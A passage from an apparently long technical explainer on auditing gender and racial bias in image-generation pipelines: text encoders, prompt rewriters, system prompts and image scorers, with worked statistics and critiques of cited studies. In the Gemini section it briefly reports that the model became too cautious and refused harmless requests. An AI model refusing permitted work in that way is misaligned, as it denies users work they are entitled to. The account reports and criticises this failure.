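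The auditor also has to test the embeddings that the generator receives. A comparison like the one for nurses normally uses a single summary embedding for the whole prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion's generator receives a separate embedding for each word or piece of a word. According to *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), FLUX.1-dev takes a summary embedding from CLIP and a sequence of embeddings from T5, so a test of CLIP alone would miss any bias that enters through T5. Newer generators may not use CLIP. Park and colleagues list Gemma-2 as the text encoder of SANA and Mistral Small as that of FLUX.2. Both encoders are language models, and the CLIP figures above do not apply to them. SANA also attaches a fixed instruction to the user's prompt, and the test has to include that instruction.

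### Association tests and what they can miss

Auditors who want to compare many encoders usually turn to the embedding association test, which psychologists' tests of implicit bias inspired. It starts from the association score $s(w,A,B)$ used earlier for "doctor", which is positive if $w$ lies closer to set $A$ than to set $B$. Here $A$ and $B$ hold pleasant and unpleasant words or images, and the test compares the scores of two groups, $X$ and $Y$:

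$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

If $X$ contains photographs of white people and $Y$ photographs of Black people, a positive $d$ means the encoder places the white group closer to pleasant things. Dividing by the standard deviation makes encoders comparable even if one encoder's cosines all lie between 0.9 and 1 and another's are widely spread.

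In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) applied 26 such tests to 131 CLIP models. The training dataset predicted the results better than the model's size or architecture did. Datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more bias, especially when a neural network did the filtering.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 194 models and measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. When the task was to recognise blond hair, that group was usually blond men, who are rare in the data. The best average on this task, 86.2 per cent, came from models trained on DFN-5B, a dataset filtered by a neural network. On a second task,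 models trained on another DFN dataset averaged 78.7 per cent, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1 per cent, although the models also differed in other ways.

The two results are compatible, because an encoder can recognise a blond man correctly and still place him further from pleasant words than a blonde woman. Neither study measured what an auditor of image generators most needs to know. The second task used by Sarridis and colleagues involved types of car, not people. The tests used by Ghate and colleagues measure pleasantness, not occupation, and some compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A better model may well learn that people find flowers more pleasant than insects, so part of the rise in "bias" could be ordinary accuracy. For an audit of doctors and nurses, $A$ and $B$ should be men and women.

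The choice of test images can also change the ranking of encoders. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models, both on a whole set of photographs and on clusters of similar ones. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on photographs with guitars. An encoder that shows little bias on studio portraits may therefore still be biased on hospital scenes.

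### When a biased embedding must produce biased pictures

Kuchlous and colleagues try to connect encoder bias to the generated images with a theorem. It gives conditions under which a neutral prompt such as "nurse" must produce an unbalanced set of images because its embedding lies very close to that of one gendered version of the prompt.

Let $p_{\text{nurse}}$ be the distribution of pictures for "nurse", and define $p_{\text{female nurse}}$ and $p_{\text{male nurse}}$ similarly. The theorem compares them by total variation distance (TV), which an earlier section used for racial shares. If half the pictures for "nurse" look like those for "female nurse" and half like those for "male nurse", and the two kinds never overlap, then $p_{\text{nurse}}$ is at a TV of 0.5 from each. A generator counts as balanced if the TV between $p_{\text{nurse}}$ and each gendered distribution is at most $1-v$,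 where $v$ is the target share for that gender.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The gendered prompts produce clearly different pictures, with a distance of at least $1-\varepsilon$ between them. Here $\varepsilon$ must be less than half the smallest target share, so for a target of half women and half men it must be below 0.25.
2. Small changes to the embedding have limited effects. If two embeddings lie a distance $\delta$ apart, the generator's denoising function for the same unfinished picture differs by at most $L\delta$, where $L$ is a constant.

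Suppose also that the embedding $e$ of "nurse" lies very close to that of "female nurse":

$$\|e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{female nurse})\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}\,L}$$

where $T$ is the length of the denoising process. The theorem then concludes that $p_{\text{nurse}}$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from $p_{\text{female nurse}}$ and at least $1-2\varepsilon$ from $p_{\text{male nurse}}$, which is too far for balance.

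The proof follows the two prompts through denoising. Call the distance between their embeddings $\delta$. By the second assumption, the two denoising functions never differ by more than $L\delta$. A standard result on random processes, Girsanov's theorem, adds up the squared differences over the whole process and bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), another measure of how much two distributions differ, by $TL^2\delta^2$. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on total variation:

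$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{nurse}},p_{\text{female nurse}})\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}}\le\sqrt{T}\,L\,\delta\le\varepsilon$$

The pictures for "male nurse" are at least $1-\varepsilon$ from those for "female nurse", and the pictures for "nurse" are within $\varepsilon$ of those for "female nurse". By the triangle inequality, the pictures for "nurse" are at least $1-2\varepsilon$ from those for "male nurse". Because $\varepsilon$ is less than $v/2$, this distance is greater than $1-v$, the most that balance allows.

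The theorem is correct, but the measured embeddings don't meet its conditions. For example, the two distances for "nurse" are 0.23 and 0.31. If the target is half women and half men, the theorem applies only when $\sqrt{T}L\times0.23$ is less than 0.25, so $\sqrt{T}L$ must be below about 1.1. The theorem would then imply that the pictures for "nurse" are more than 0.5 away from those for "male nurse". But the bound in the proof also limits that distance to $\sqrt{T}L\times0.31$, so $\sqrt{T}L$ would have to be above 1.6, which contradicts the first requirement.

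The same reasoning gives a quick check for any occupation. Proving that a generator misses a target of half men and half women requires the farther gendered prompt to be more than twice as far away as the nearer one, whatever the values of $T$ and $L$. The ratio is 1.35 for nurses, and the largest among the twelve occupations is 1.67, for firefighters. A more lenient target makes the condition stricter. Proving that a generator falls short of even 10 per cent men would require a ratio above 18.

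Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the closeness they need is "extremely strong", so they also ran experiments. They describe an unbiased embedding as a necessary condition for balanced pictures, but the theorem establishes that only for extreme bias. It leaves open whether a bias as small as the one for "nurse" affects the pictures.

### Balanced images with biased embeddings

In most generators, the encoder and the training images are biased in the same direction, so a skewed output could come from either. Kuchlous and colleagues separated the two by training a small diffusion model from scratch on balanced images and giving it biased embeddings.

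They used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training pictures, with 6,000 pictures of men and 6,000 of women in each of three categories: nurses, philosophers and generic people. To keep gender as the main difference within each category, they asked for white people with black hair and specified the clothing and setting. Every nurse wore blue scrubs in a hospital, and every philosopher wore a tweed jacket in a library.

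The embeddings came from word2vec, an older model that represents single words and whose gender bias other researchers had studied closely. They did not use CLIP. The cosine similarities and the results were as follows:

| Word | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Usable pictures | Women in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 139 | 50.4% |
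| Philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 130 | 44.6% |

The output was biased in the same direction as the embeddings, although the training pictures were balanced in every category. The training method could explain this. Each picture was an example for several words, so a picture of a female nurse was an example of "woman", "nurse" and "person". All the examples for "woman" showed women. A network that responds similarly to similar embeddings will carry some of that association over to "nurse", whose embedding is closer to "woman" than to "man".

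The evidence is weak, however. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for nurses and 8.5 for philosophers. If the true share were 50 per cent, chance would produce a result at least as skewed as the one for nurses a little more than 5 per cent of the time, and a result at least as skewed as the one for philosophers about 25 per cent of the time. The 15-point difference between the two occupations is more convincing, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2 per cent of the time.

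The pictures were also only 64 pixels wide and often poor. Of the 170 pictures for "nurse", the researchers discarded 61 because the quality was too low, the gender was unclear or the occupation looked wrong. Two reviewers agreed on labels for the rest. Depending on whom the discarded pictures showed, women could have made up from 38 to 74 per cent of all 170. Kuchlous and colleagues report only one training run, and a second with a different random start would have helped show whether the result was stable.

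The experiment is still valuable because it is the only one here that separates encoder bias from data bias. Its results make it likely that biased embeddings alone can skew a generator's output. They don't show how large the effect is in Stable Diffusion, which learns from full captions and far more images, so it may rely less on what it learned about neighbouring prompts.

### Two studies of whether encoder bias carries over

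Two 2025 studies tested whether bias in an encoder's embeddings predicts bias in the tasks people use it for, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval, in which a model searches a collection for the images that best match a text, or the texts that best match an image. In one test, they measured how much closer a model placed each of 1,000 face images of Black women to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched each face, and averaged the pleasantness of the words in them. The model tended to retrieve unpleasant sentences for the faces it placed closer to unpleasant words. Across 114 such analyses, covering six groups and three models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.83.

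Ramos and colleagues studied systems that continue training after CLIP is added to them. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias, and connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3. Training changed only a small network that translated between CLIP and Phi-3. They then measured bias in the finished systems' captions and answers to questions about pictures. None of the 28 correlations between CLIP's bias and the finished system's bias was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

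The two studies probably disagree largely because they correlated different things. In retrieval, the model ranks sentences by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and that of the face. The bias measure uses the same kind of similarity, so a high correlation is partly built in. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial, because its strength differs between groups. In one test with the model BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men. This variation supports their reply, but a low average correlation would still be surprising.

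The retrieval study also compared images within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compared different models. Comparing models is closer to a developer's choice between encoders, but Ramos and colleagues had only ten. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual level. By a rough calculation, a true correlation of 0.5 would pass that test only about three times in ten, whereas one of 0.83 would usually pass. The study by Ramos and colleagues is therefore good evidence against a strong and consistent link, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

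Another explanation, from Ramos and colleagues, is that training removes the differences between encoders. The small network has to translate every CLIP model's embeddings into a form that the same language model can use, so the results end up alike. By the researchers' measure, the average similarity between the ten models rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 afterwards. The measure compares long lists of similarities between images, and such lists tend to look alike when most entries are positive. The rise is therefore only suggestive, though they call it proof.

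### What is known about image generators

Neither study trained or tested an image generator. Like the systems in the second study, a generator such as Stable Diffusion has a network that learns to interpret the output of a fixed encoder. With enough pictures of nurses, it could learn their gender balance from the pictures, and the encoder's bias might then matter little. But the generator is far larger than the translating network that Ramos and colleagues trained, and no fixed language model forces different encoders towards the same result.

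Direct comparisons find a link between gender bias in the text encoder and gender bias in the output. In *LightFair* (2025), researchers generated 500 pictures for each of 80 occupations with Stable Diffusion and measured how much closer each occupation's text embedding was to the average image of one gender than to that of the other. Occupations with a larger gap also had a stronger gender bias in their pictures. For text-to-video models, *FAIRT2V* (2026) reports that the gender shares in 100 videos for each of 16 occupations closely followed the text encoder's gender bias. Kuchlous and colleagues found only a mild correlation across 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but they used CLIP to label the pictures, which could have inflated or weakened the correlation.

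*LightFair* also makes the stronger claim, based on six occupations, that the generator amplifies the encoder's bias. The researchers compare a gap between text embeddings with a gap between averaged image embeddings. If 80 per cent of the pictures for "doctor" show men, their average embedding will be close to the average for pictures of male doctors for that reason alone. The second gap therefore mostly reflects the share of men, and its scale has no fixed relation to that of the first.

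All of these correlations have the same weakness as the comparison with LAION's statistics. The encoder and generator both learned from web data in which most nurses are probably women, so their biases would agree even if the encoder's bias had no effect on the generator. *LightFair* instead retrained the encoder, and the generated images became less biased. This shows that changing the encoder can shift the output, but the new embeddings might have been compensating for a bias in the generator.

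A convincing test would train the same generator on the same pictures, at a realistic scale, with two encoders that differ only in bias. Until someone does that, an encoder score is most useful for deciding how many pictures to generate for each prompt when the total is limited. Prompts with higher scores should get more, but even those with low scores need some, because the generator can have a bias that the encoder lacks.

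## Auditing the language model that rewrites the prompt

A text encoder may place "botanist" slightly closer to men than to women, but a language model that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the generator can explicitly specify a man. Rewriters add detail because generators tend to follow detailed prompts more closely. Given the prompt "a botanist", a rewriter might add a lush garden full of exotic plants, and it may also add a gender, an age or an ethnicity that the user never mentioned.

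In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to expand the names of 256 occupations. It turned "a credit analyst" into a young woman in her late twenties, "a home health aide" into a woman in her late forties, and "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard. It referred to the accountant as "they" but described them as wearing a tie.

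### System prompts that change the embedding

Some pipelines use a language model as the text encoder without having it rewrite the prompt. SANA and Qwen-Image, for example, do this and put a system prompt before the user's words. The language model computes each word's representation partly from the words before it, so the representation of "botanist" changes with the system prompt.

SANA's instruction is to produce an "Enhanced prompt" with colours, shapes and textures, although the pipeline never generates that text. FLUX.2's is to give structured responses "without speculation". Neither instruction specifies a particular kind of person, nor does Qwen-Image's. If these instructions add bias, they probably do so by encouraging the model to fill in details. For a prompt about a botanist, those details may include the gender the model associates with botanists.

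### Comparing generators with and without language models

Park and colleagues tested six generators in December 2025 and added FLUX.2 and OmniGen2 in a 2026 revision. Four of the eight use a language model to process the prompt. The benchmark has 1,024 prompts at four levels of complexity, with 256 at each level:

1. an occupation, such as "a CEO"
2. an occupation with one attribute, such as "an Asian CEO"
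3. the same with an action or setting, such as "an Asian CEO is listening to music"
4. an occupation expanded by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

Each generator drew ten pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled the main person's gender, age, ethnicity and body type. For each attribute that the prompt left open, the researchers computed

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{u}\|}{\sqrt{1-1/N}}$$

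where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the shares of the $N$ groups among the ten pictures and $\mathbf{u}$ lists equal shares. The score is 0 for equal shares and 1 if everyone belongs to the same group. With two genders, a score of 0.9 means that on average 95 per cent of the pictures for a prompt show the same gender. The score doesn't record which gender that is, so it measures uniformity and not whether the pictures fit a stereotype. It also can't reach zero in practice, since ten pictures from a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.25 on average by chance.

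In the six-generator comparison, SANA and Qwen-Image had the highest overall scores, and the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the lowest. This is weak evidence against language models, because the generators also differ in training data, size and design. The ranking also depends on the labeller. When GPT-4o labelled the pictures, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no such language model, scored 0.886 and SANA scored 0.859.

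### Removing the system prompt

A stronger test changes only the system prompt within one generator. The table gives the results averaged over all four levels, along with those for FairPro, a remedy that Park and colleagues propose:

| Setting | SANA, gender | SANA, all attributes | Qwen-Image, gender | Qwen-Image, all attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
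| No system prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.890 |
| FairPro | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.816 | 0.844 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the overall scores by only about 0.01, and SANA's gender score rose. These results don't support the original abstract's claim that system prompts are "a primary driver" of bias. With InternVL3 as the labeller instead, Qwen-Image scored 0.848 on plain occupations with its system prompt and 0.844 without it, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.756. The system prompt therefore accounts for very little of the gap between the two generators.

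The effect on the language model itself was larger. Park and colleagues asked it to choose between sentences such as "He is a botanist" and "She is a botanist". Without the system prompt, 27 per cent of the occupations that had leaned male became neutral, as did 36 per cent of those that had leaned female. The gender associations in the text embeddings also weakened substantially. An auditor who tested only the text would expect the pictures to change much more than they did.

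The researchers also tried to read what SANA's language model adds to the prompt. They had it write out its answer to the system prompt and user prompt ten times, then checked whether the most common gender in the texts matched the most common gender in the pictures. For "a farmer", all ten texts used male words and all ten pictures showed men. The genders matched for 64 per cent of prompts that named only an occupation, 55 per cent of those with an attribute and 53 per cent of those with an action or setting.

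These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80 per cent of occupations were mostly male in the texts and 80 per cent in the pictures, the two would agree on 68 per cent of occupations by chance. Texts with no clear gender would lower that figure, so 64 per cent may still be better than chance. The revised paper treats the texts as a diagnostic probe because the generator never receives them.

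### When the rewriter produces text

The fourth level of the benchmark is closer to a pipeline with a real rewriter. By InternVL3's labels, all six original generators scored higher on the expanded prompts than on plain occupations. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, rose from 0.756 to 0.841. The main labeller's results were less consistent. Qwen-Image rose from 0.859 to 0.940, but SANA fell from 0.857 to 0.848.

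But this test generated all ten pictures for each occupation from a single expansion. Suppose a rewriter specifies a woman in half of its expansions of "a credit analyst" and a man in the other half. Users would see equal numbers of women and men, yet ten pictures from any one expansion would all show the same gender and score 1. To measure what users see, an auditor needs a new expansion for every picture.

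### FairPro

FairPro replaces the default system prompt with one written for each request. The generator's language model receives the user's prompt and an instruction to identify stereotypes that the default might encourage, then writes a new system prompt to avoid them. For "an accountant", the output of Qwen-Image's language model included an observation that people often picture accountants as middle-aged men and an instruction to show various genders, ages and backgrounds. The pipeline then encodes the user's prompt with the new system prompt.

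Based on the gender scores in the table, the average share of the more common gender fell from about 95 to 89 per cent for SANA and from 96 to 91 per cent for Qwen-Image. This is a real improvement, but most prompts still produced mainly one gender, and the results for age hardly changed.

Both the user's prompt and the reasoning step seem to matter. On plain occupations, a fixed fairness instruction raised the bias score from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA and from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image, although the paper's text calls this a minimal reduction. FairPro lowered the scores to 0.746 and 0.804.

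Writing the new system prompt takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5 per cent to the time Qwen-Image needs per picture (about 35 seconds) and 23 per cent to the time SANA needs (about 7 seconds). On plain occupations, SANA's CLIP score for fit to the prompt fell from 0.275 to 0.262, while Qwen-Image's stayed at 0.277. Park and colleagues had found that bias and fit rise together across prompt types and concluded that better fit reduces fairness. Qwen-Image's result suggests that this trade-off is avoidable.

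The bias scores leave out any attribute that the prompt names, so they can't show whether "an Asian CEO" still produces an Asian person under FairPro. The benchmark also has no historical scenes. An instruction to diversify is most likely to go wrong in these two cases.

### DALL-E 3 and Gemini

DALL-E 3 was an early product to use a rewriter to add diversity. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 wrote the prompts that the generator received. In a 2023 trial of an early version, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned the rewriter's instructions so that it would describe a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified who should appear.

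OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriter on how closely they followed its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step raised it to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

The rewriter also made unwanted changes. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. In the OpenAI forum post *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a user complained that the rewriter had added several ethnicities to a story about the user's own childhood. Even an appropriate addition can affect the wrong person. When one prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him also tended to look Asian, although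 the prompt didn't specify the violinist's ethnicity.

Rewriting the prompts didn't remove the skew. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), 86 per cent of the people DALL-E 3 generated from prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", were men, and 90 per cent were white. For the newer 4o image generator, the figures were 79 and 67 per cent. The earlier trial had found mostly women, but it used requests from real users.

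Google had the opposite problem with Gemini. In February 2024, it paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people about three weeks after launch (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to show white people.

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan mentions "tuning" but not a prompt rewriter, so his statement doesn't show which component caused the errors in historical images.

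Whichever component caused these errors, a simple check for demographic words would not have prevented them. "A Viking" names no ethnicity, so a rewriter that diversifies every prompt without one would treat it like "a doctor". Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, note that attempts to reduce bias have failed both by leaving pictures uniform and by adding diversity where it doesn't belong.

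OpenAI's addendum includes a test for the second problem. The test uses prompts such as "the founding fathers" and measures how often the people in the images match what the history or wording implies. DALL-E 3 scored 92 per cent and 4o 97 per cent.

### What current products disclose

OpenAI still rewrites prompts. According to its developer documentation, *Image generation*, a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt when it uses the image tool. The response includes the new text in a field called `revised_prompt`. Developers can also call the image model directly through a separate interface, which lets auditors approximate turning the rewriter off.

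Microsoft offered less control over DALL-E 3, which it retired from its Azure service in March 2026. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* says that customers couldn't disable or customise the rewriting, though they could read the result. An earlier page, *What is prompt transformation?*, suggested adding a sentence that told the rewriter to use the prompt "AS-IS". The language model might not follow that instruction, so an auditor who relied on it would have had to check that the revised prompt matched the original.

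Newer products can also reason about a request before drawing it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that researches and develops a basic prompt. In a safety test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 22.0 per cent of the unfiltered pictures broke the rules in standard mode and 6.7 per cent in thinking mode. The rate was lower in thinking mode because the model often changed the request into a safe one. Such changes could also affect who appears in the pictures, so auditors should test each mode separately. Neither that card nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports demographic results.

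### Testing a rewriter

The auditor starts by sending each prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and saving every rewrite. Text costs much less to generate than pictures, so an auditor who can't afford 400 pictures of "a botanist" can still afford 400 rewrites of the prompt. The prompts should cover the languages users write in. UX Magazine's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* reports that DALL-E 3 often turned a request in Burmese for a picture of a man into a prompt for a Burmese man, but did nothing similar for some other languages.

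Next, the auditor counts how many rewrites specify a gender, age or ethnicity for the main person. A plain word search produces many errors. Park and colleagues' word list includes "white" and "black" as ethnicities, but their expanded prompts often mention white lab coats, and the credit analyst wears a black suit. In the prompt about the home health aide, "elderly" describes the patient rather than the aide. A language model can label the main person more reliably if someone checks a sample by hand.

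The auditor then generates pictures with the rewriter on and off, keeping the generator, settings and, if possible, seeds the same. If the pipeline has no rewritten text, the auditor can remove or replace the system prompt instead. With a rewriter, the share of women in the pictures is

$$s = r_w s_w + r_m s_m + r_0 s_0$$

where $r_w$, $r_m$ and $r_0$ are the fractions of rewrites that specify a woman, a man or neither, and $s_w$, $s_m$ and $s_0$ are the shares of women in the resulting pictures.

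Suppose that 25 per cent of the rewrites for "a botanist" specify a woman, 15 per cent a man and 60 per cent neither, and that women appear in 98, 2 and 20 per cent of the resulting images, respectively. Overall, about 37 per cent of the images show women. If the plain prompt gives 30 per cent, the rewriter has raised the share of women by 7 points. An auditor who only counted gendered words would assume that rewrites without a gender still give 30 per cent women, and so would expect an overall share of 43 per cent. Those rewrites actually give 20 per cent, perhaps because the rewriter added details such as a beard or a tie.

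A third set of pictures can separate the two effects. The auditor replaces phrases such as "a woman in her late forties" with "a person" in the rewritten prompts, leaves everything else unchanged, and generates pictures from the result. Differences between these pictures and those from the plain prompt are due to the added scenery and clothing, while differences from the pictures made with the full rewrite are due to the demographic words.

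The whole test needs prompts that specify an identity as well as prompts that leave it open:

| Type of prompt | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Someone walking a dog | Share of each group |
| Identity stated | A white veterinarian with a dog | How often the picture matches |
| Identity implied by history | The founding fathers | How often the picture matches |
| Identity stated against history | A Black Viking | How often the picture matches |

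The audit includes the last type because OpenAI's stated policy is to follow an explicit request even when the result is historically inaccurate. The auditor should also compare refusal rates between groups, for example by requesting a white teacher and a Black teacher in otherwise identical prompts.

Each type of prompt needs its own score, because a rewriter that added a random identity to every prompt would do very well on the open prompts and badly on the rest. A rewriter that never added anything would leave the generator's skew unchanged. Historical prompts also need their own sample, because they may be too rare in ordinary use to appear often in a general sample. An auditor needs about 320 pictures from each system to reliably detect a difference like the one between DALL-E 3's 92 per cent and 4o's 97 per cent.

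## Auditing the model that scores the images

A scorer gives an image a number, usually for how well the image fits the prompt or how much people are likely to like it. Pipelines use scorers in three ways. In Best-of-N selection, the user sees the candidate with the highest score. Developers can also steer or fine-tune a generator to produce images that score higher. And when they compare generators, they often treat the one with the higher average score as better. If a scorer gives slightly higher scores to images of male doctors than to images of female doctors, selection will show users more male doctors, fine-tuning may teach the generator to draw more of them, and comparisons will favour generators that already do.

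The size of the effect can differ a lot between these uses, because selection can only choose among images the generator has already produced, while steering can make it produce images it would almost never produce otherwise.

### CLIPScore for doctors and nurses

CLIPScore is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt, so it contains whatever CLIP associates with the prompt's words. For *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored all of them against both words:

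| Prompt | Photographs of men | Photographs of women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 |

The women's photographs scored lower than the men's for "doctor" and higher for "nurse", so lower photo quality alone can't explain the difference. The two sets could still have differed in content, for example if more of the women wore scrubs. The paper doesn't report how many photographs it used.

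The paper states that a generator drawing only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5 per cent higher than a balanced one. But by the paper's own figures, the stereotyped generator would average 0.817 over the two prompts and the balanced one 0.796, a lead of 2.5 per cent. The stereotyped generator would lead by 5.2 per cent over one that draws only female doctors and only male nurses.

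Even a 2.5 per cent difference in score could decide a close comparison or make a debiasing method seem to harm quality. FairPro, which writes a new system prompt for each request, lowered SANA's CLIP score by about 5 per cent on plain occupations, but it moved only about 6 pictures in 100 to the less common gender. Even with a gender gap in scores as large as the one for "nurse", that shift would lower the score by less than half a per cent. Gender bias in CLIPScore therefore probably explains no more than a tenth of SANA's drop, although biases about age or race could also contribute.

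### When a scorer's errors are the same for every group

Kuchlous and colleagues propose a fairness condition for scorers called multiaccuracy. Take a group of images, such as those of female doctors, and compare the scorer's average for them with the average of their true scores. The scorer is multiaccurate if the two averages differ by at most a small amount $\alpha$ for every group on the auditor's list:

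$$\left|\operatorname{mean}_{i\in I}\left[s^*(b,i)-s(b,i)\right]\right|\le\alpha$$

Here $I$ is the group of images, $b$ is the prompt, $s$ is the score the scorer gives and $s^*$ is the true score. In practice, people have to supply the true scores by rating how well each image in a fixed set fits the prompt.

Suppose that male and female doctors fit the prompt equally well on average. A multiaccurate scorer then gives any generator's images an average score within $\alpha$ of the true average, whatever the mix of men and women, because the overall average is a weighted average of the group averages. The average scores of two generators that differ only in that mix can't differ by more than $2\alpha$. An auditor can also infer error from a gap in scores. If the photographs of men and women fit "nurse" equally well, a gap of 0.061 between their average scores means that the average error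 for at least one group is 0.03 or more.

Multiaccuracy keeps each group's average score accurate, so it is more useful for ranking generators than for Best-of-N selection. In one of the paper's examples, the true scores for images of male doctors and images of female doctors are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scorer gives each image of a man its correct score but gives every image of a woman 0.5. Both averages are correct, yet every image of a man with a score above 0.5 ranks above every image of a woman. In a batch of two men and two women, an image of a man would be selected 75 per cent of the time.

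A stricter condition, multicalibration, requires the average error to be small at every level of true quality, which rules out this example. But it still allows one group's scores to vary more than the other's, and this difference is enough to skew a Best-of-N selection, as calculated in an earlier section.

### Subclass scoring

Kuchlous and colleagues also tested a simple remedy called subclass scoring, which compares each image with "male doctor" and "female doctor" instead of "doctor" and keeps the higher score. This avoids penalizing pictures of women for the fact that "doctor" lies closer to men in CLIP's embeddings. For both doctors and nurses, the average subclass score stayed roughly constant as the researchers changed the share of men in the image set, while the ordinary score changed with it.

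Another method, which averages the image embeddings and then scores the average, was about as biased as ordinary CLIPScore. It could also give a high score to a set of images whose average embedding happens to be close to the prompt's, even if none of the images fits the prompt.

Subclass scoring gives every image its own score, so a pipeline could also use it to select images, although the experiment measured only averages for two occupations. The developer has to choose the groups, and two genders and four races already require eight comparisons per image. The groups also have to make sense for the prompt, which they often won't for historical figures. CLIP might match men with "male doctor" more closely than women with "female doctor", which would leave a gap between their scores. An auditor can check for this by comparing the two averages before relying on the method.

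### Early evidence from steering

Before diffusion models became standard, some developers made pictures by using CLIP to steer a generator called VQGAN, repeatedly changing the picture to bring its CLIP embedding closer to the prompt's. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) started with portraits of people who had stated their own race and steered the images towards the prompt "an American person". Skin became lighter for people of every race. In portraits of Black people, a patch of forehead was 35 per cent brighter after 80 steps.

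Brightness is a crude measure because steering can also change the lighting, so a test like this benefits from a comparison with a prompt such as "a person". The test still shows how steering differs from selection. Steering turned the existing person into a white person, whereas selection with CLIP would have required an image of a white person among those already generated.

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) removes the generator and adjusts an image directly until CLIP's embedding of it matches the prompt. A second CLIP model labelled all 100 images made for "A successful student in university" as men. This model could recognise women, since it labelled all 100 images for "A successful female student in university" as women, but it may have shared the first model's associations.

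Fine-tuning a model on CLIPScore can also transfer bias, though the measured effect is small. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a captioning model using a metric as the reward. The rate of gender errors rose from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent with CLIPScore and fell to 1.2 per cent with CIDEr, which compares the words with captions written by people. The researchers suggest that CIDEr rewards getting each word right, including the gendered ones, while CLIPScore rewards only overall similarity between the caption and the image.

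### Optimising the starting noise

Most current scorers try to predict human preferences as well as fit. The largest audit of them here comes from Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, who tested six:

| Scorer | Basis of the score |
|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity between the embeddings of the image and the prompt |
| VQAScore | The probability that a question-answering model says "yes" when asked whether the image shows the text |
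| LAION Aesthetic | A prediction of beauty from CLIP's image embedding, which ignores the prompt |
| PickScore | Choices that anonymous users of a web app made between images |
| ImageReward | Annotators' ratings and rankings for fit, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPS | Annotators' rankings for quality and fit, with quality counting more |

PickScore and HPS are versions of CLIP that developers fine-tuned on human choices.

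The audit used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator and prompt alone and changes only the starting noise. If $G(\varepsilon,p)$ is the picture that the generator draws from noise $\varepsilon$ and prompt $p$, and $R$ is the scorer, ReNO looks for

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}R(G(\varepsilon,p),p)$$

It calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score most, makes that change and repeats this 100 times. An extra term keeps the noise similar to the noise the generator was trained on. The researchers ran it on SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, which each produce an image in one step.

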